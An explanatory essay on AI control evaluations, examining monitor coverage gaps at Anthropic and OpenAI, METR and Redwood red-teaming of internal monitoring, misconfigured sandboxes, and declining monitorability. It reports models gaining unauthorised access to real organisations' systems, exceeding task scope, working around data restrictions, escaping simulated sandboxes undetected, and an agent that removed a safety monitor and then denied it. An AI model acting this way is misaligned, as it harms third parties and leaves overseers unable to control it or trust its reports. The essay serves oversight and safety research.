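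## Do the safeguards in use match the safeguards tested?

A control evaluation can overstate safety if the company doesn't run the safeguards it tested, even if the evaluation had a strong red team, the right environment and plenty of trials. In deployment, the monitor may read only part of the agents' work, be switched off, or have changed since the test.

In the earlier example, the safeguards caught 60 of 100 attacks and five succeeded unnoticed, for a score of 60/65, or 92.3%. Suppose the company connects the monitor to only 90% of its agents' work, attacks are spread evenly across all the work, and every attack the monitor caught would have succeeded without it. The monitor now catches 54 attacks and 11 succeed, so the score falls to 54/65, or 83.1%. Under these assumptions, the real score is the tested score multiplied by the share of work the monitor covers.

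The score falls less if some of the caught attacks would have failed anyway. If only 20 of the 60 would have worked, the score falls to 54/61, or 88.5%. But if the model can tell which work nobody monitors and attacks only there, it is never caught and the score is 0%.

Timing can also differ between the test and deployment. An evaluator may count an attack as caught when a monitor flags the finished record, but a company's reviewers may not see the alert until the next day. If 15 of the 60 caught attacks had done irreversible harm by then, the safeguards would have stopped only 45 of the 65 attacks in time, or 69.2%.

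### Monitoring in Anthropic's case for safety

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, shows how much weight a developer puts on tests of its monitoring. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, four of which show the balance between capability, alignment and safeguards.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgment | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | 9 pages |
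| Models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown | Very unlikely | 12 pages |
| Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or limited to certain contexts | Likely | 10 pages |
| Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Under 1 page |

The last row is closest to what a control evaluation measures, since it covers the case where a model is working against its developer and nobody knows. It is also where Anthropic is least confident. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that the model is misaligned and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards mitigate the harm. The risk of unmitigated harm would be 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8%. The alignment claim would have reduced the risk by a factor of 50 and the safeguards by a factor of 2.5. A much better monitor would help,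 but the argument would still depend mostly on the model not being misaligned.

The evaluations of Anthropic's automated monitoring take up about three pages of an appendix. This monitoring is "offline", meaning it reviews agents' actions afterward instead of blocking them. Anthropic lists other measures that can block harm, including sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach), reviews of code changes and classifiers that stop certain actions. It also makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats. This distinction matters for any monitoring score, because an alert after the fact can help a company undo a harmful code change but can't recover stolen model weights.

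Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In April, it had rated the risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would need to speed up its work on mitigations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Those incidents happened outside any control evaluation. By August, staff were also making heavy use of Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

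Anthropic also disclosed safeguards that had not been running. Thezvi's commentary on the document, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on conversations with contractors. These classifiers guard against misuse by people, so the gap is little evidence about scheming. But a test during those eleven months could have given the classifiers an excellent score without revealing that they weren't running on contractors' conversations.

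The offline monitoring had gaps too. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the risk report for security specialists, notes that the monitoring didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Two weeks after publishing the risk report, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

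Anthropic had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a new classifier before resuming most of them. These changes probably made the company safer, so an old score might now be too low for some of its work. Whether too high or too low, the score would apply to a system the company no longer runs.

### What METR found in its reviews

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but doubted parts of the argument for them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also found that several of the report's supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

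METR's main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, which tested whether the model had bad intentions. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught, and suspected there was more. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

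A later discovery makes that last piece of evidence look a little weaker. In August, Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during an evaluation in January. This doesn't contradict METR's remark, which was about public use. But nobody noticed the incident for about seven months, so incidents in public use may have been missed too.

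METR also tested some of the safeguards directly when its researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reported that he found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since patched, and that none severely undermined the main claims in the sabotage report. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026), an account of METR's wider work, lists overly broad permissions and work that ran outside the monitoring among the weaknesses. Rein also found that the models were very bad at key parts of a covert operation, and so couldn't do meaningful damage at the time.

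METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, describes the same combination of weak safeguards and weak attackers. METR drew on models and internal information shared by the companies, its own evaluations, published documents and an embedded red-teaming exercise. It assessed whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

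METR considered what agents could do (means), whether they might try (motive), and whether the safeguards would let them succeed (opportunity). It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a minimal rogue deployment. Creating one that could survive serious efforts to find and stop it is much harder, and the models' poor execution was an important obstacle. The safeguards therefore deserve less credit than a lack of disasters might suggest.

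By October, the models were stronger and METR was more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the "low" rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

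Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They could judge the written case for the monitoring but couldn't inspect the monitoring itself.

Their reason for agreeing may not last. As Clymer warned, a margin that depends on weak models shrinks as the models improve. METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's case, on AI that automates AI research, suggest that such limits may already be weakening. In May, METR (2026) found that the February document didn't adequately support its conclusion on that risk.

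In November, METR reviewed the August version with much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that underestimates its models' ability to speed up research could also underestimate their ability to evade a monitor, though the two abilities are different.

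### How much of OpenAI's agent activity was monitored

The most detailed public figures on coverage come from METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a 61-page internal report that mainly covers what fraction of the agents' activity the system monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert it. They could read OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

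METR and Redwood Research estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of one type of agent traffic at OpenAI was eligible for monitoring, and reported "substantial uncertainty in both directions". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), the estimate covers only internal agents that used models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Responses API, an interface through which software calls its models.

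"Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor, though errors or overload could have kept some of it from getting there. The estimate excludes agents on a separate service for internal research, whose traffic the researchers couldn't measure. The monitor didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, although OpenAI told the researchers that it had monitored some of them between March and June. The 75% to 94% is therefore not the share of all OpenAI's agent activity that a monitor read.

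For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the eligible share was 99.2%, but about 10% of that eligible traffic probably never reached the monitor between May and July. OpenAI hadn't logged the data needed for a precise figure. Its staff had found the problem before the exercise and fixed it while the researchers were there.

The earlier formula shows how much such gaps could matter to a score of 92.3%.

| Traffic | Share covered | Score if attacks are spread evenly |
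|---|---|---|
| Responses API, lower estimate | 75% | 69.2% |
| Responses API, upper estimate | 94% | 86.8% |
| Codex, eligible | 99.2% | 91.6% |
| Codex, after the 10% gap | About 89% | About 82% |

These scores are illustrations, since 92.3% is made up and traffic only roughly tracks opportunities to attack. A monitor that misses one part of an agent's work may still catch the attack in another part. But even 99.2% coverage gives little protection against a model that can identify the uncovered 0.8%.

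The Codex figures also show why coverage needs an outside check. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic was unmonitored. The two figures describe different coverage and different months, so the March statement may have been accurate. But a reader who relied on it in June could have been wrong about the unmonitored share by a factor of around 100.

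The researchers found several vulnerabilities that agents could have used to avoid or interfere with the monitor, and they couldn't always check whether any agent had done so. More reassuringly, information they saw suggested that the monitor failed on less than 0.2% of requests, and with minor exceptions it received the full record that the agent saw.

OpenAI told METR that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, and described large changes to the system's intended coverage. METR hasn't evaluated either claim. The findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so they can't show how much OpenAI monitors now.

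Outsiders also can't tell how serious the unpublished findings are. METR had agreed to publish only a brief account, and OpenAI could redact whatever it considered confidential. METR had no independent right to describe what OpenAI removed, though it stands by each finding it published.

Agents can disable safeguards themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, mentions a GPT-6 Astra agent at OpenAI that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. If agents have permission to change the systems that monitor them, a measurement of safeguard coverage may be out of date the next day.

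### Barriers that were missing

Companies often rely on several safeguards at once and multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of attacks and a sandbox independently fails to stop 1% of them. The chance that an attack gets past both is 0.05%. If someone has misconfigured the sandbox so that it stops no attacks, the chance is 100 times higher, at 5%, even though the monitor works as well as it did in the test.

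Anthropic discovered a missing barrier of this kind in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 July it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

A fourth case, the January one involving Opus 4.6, came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four cases the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations.

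Anthropic's search for incidents was also incomplete at first. The company looked through about 141,000 records in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, but its automated search missed the set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This makes a fifth incident of similar severity less likely, though either stage of the search could have missed one.

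Another incident, with a different cause, occurred in a UK AISI test where Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did in such tests at the time. The testers were relying on the model to stay within the task, so no barrier had failed. UK AISI has since stopped enabling access by default.

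Milder cases also occurred outside tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents.

The incidents don't directly show whether control scores are too high, because a control score is a prediction about an attacker that hides its aims from safeguards that are running. Nobody had told the models to sabotage their developer, and in the four misconfigured evaluations the models had been told that the targets were simulated. The models had also been asked to carry out cyberattacks, and the testers had turned off the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released models, as is standard in such tests.

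The four incidents found among 481 million records don't give a failure rate either, because almost none of those records contained an attempt that a safeguard needed to stop. The closest thing to a test was Anthropic's later rerun of its monitoring on one of the incidents, but the model in that incident was mistaken about its situation, and a scheming model might leave a record that is either more suspicious or less.

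The incidents do provide evidence about an assumption that control evaluations usually leave untested, which is that the intended safeguards are actually in place. People who built and ran the evaluations believed for months that a barrier was in place, and the model had been told so, but the barrier was missing.

### How long a score stays valid

A company can keep the safeguards it tested unchanged and still lose protection, because a monitor's performance depends on the monitorability of the model it watches. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

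In May 2026, UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews to forecast how oversight might weaken. UK AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of these properties were weakening faster than expected.

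A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, while the best model UK AISI had tested before it managed only six-minute problems. The 40-minute figure is somewhat above UK AISI's earlier estimate for Astra. A model that can reason for longer without writing anything down can do more of its planning where a monitor can't read it.

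Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

The result most relevant to safety scores comes from a test in which researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the version with the weakest safeguards, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model, code-named DERWENT.

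The 45% leaves out runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of the total for Mythos 5.2. Counting each refusal as a safe outcome would lower the figure to about 16% (0.36 × 45%), but that would be the wrong figure for a control evaluation, because a model trying to escape wouldn't refuse. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A better-protected sandbox might therefore show a much smaller change.

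Suppose a company had tested its monitor against one of the earlier models and found that 15% of attempts got through. If it then switched to a model like Mythos 5.2 and kept the same monitor connected to at least as many agents, 45% would get through. That is three times the rate it had measured, though the earlier result would still be accurate for the old model.

A safety score should therefore come with a list of the models it applies to, and a company should treat the score as out of date when it deploys a new model. Greenblatt and colleagues propose repeating a full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective training compute. That could be too slow if a change in training makes a model's reasoning harder to read without using much more compute. Quick tests of how well each new model can be monitored would help the company notice such a change.

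Some safeguards may avoid the decline. In the Elo study, monitors improved faster than attackers when both sides had better instructions, but a company gets that benefit only if it upgrades its monitor. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

### Checking the monitoring from inside

Someone has to check inside the company whether a monitor is connected to every agent and whether it has changed since last month, because a published score can't show either. In September 2026, the leaders of frontier AI companies committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or disprove.

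For monitoring, monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six claims, including the two on coverage and detection mentioned at the start. Another is that the monitors can be trusted, which matters because developers often build them from their own internal models. They also ask whether the company would properly disclose an incident that its monitors detected.

A safety score is easy to misread without evidence on coverage and on whether the monitor can be trusted. With a score of 92.3% and coverage of 90%, the safeguards would stop 83.1% of attacks under the earlier assumptions. If there were also a 10% chance that the monitor was helping the attacker and would report nothing, the expected figure would fall to about 75%. Raising the score from 92.3% to 95% would add about two points to that figure, while closing the coverage gap would add about eight.

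The six claims leave out containment, such as sandboxes and measures that block actions before they happen. An evaluator could confirm all six and still miss a misconfigured sandbox like the one in Anthropic's evaluations. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a wider scope that covers agent monitoring, security controls and permissions, and model alignment. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months, which would make it harder to keep using an outdated score.

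Apollo Research has begun to try the approach. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. METR had no such right for redactions in its summer exercise. The Apollo staff will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. The four listed areas don't include the share of OpenAI's agents that its monitors cover.
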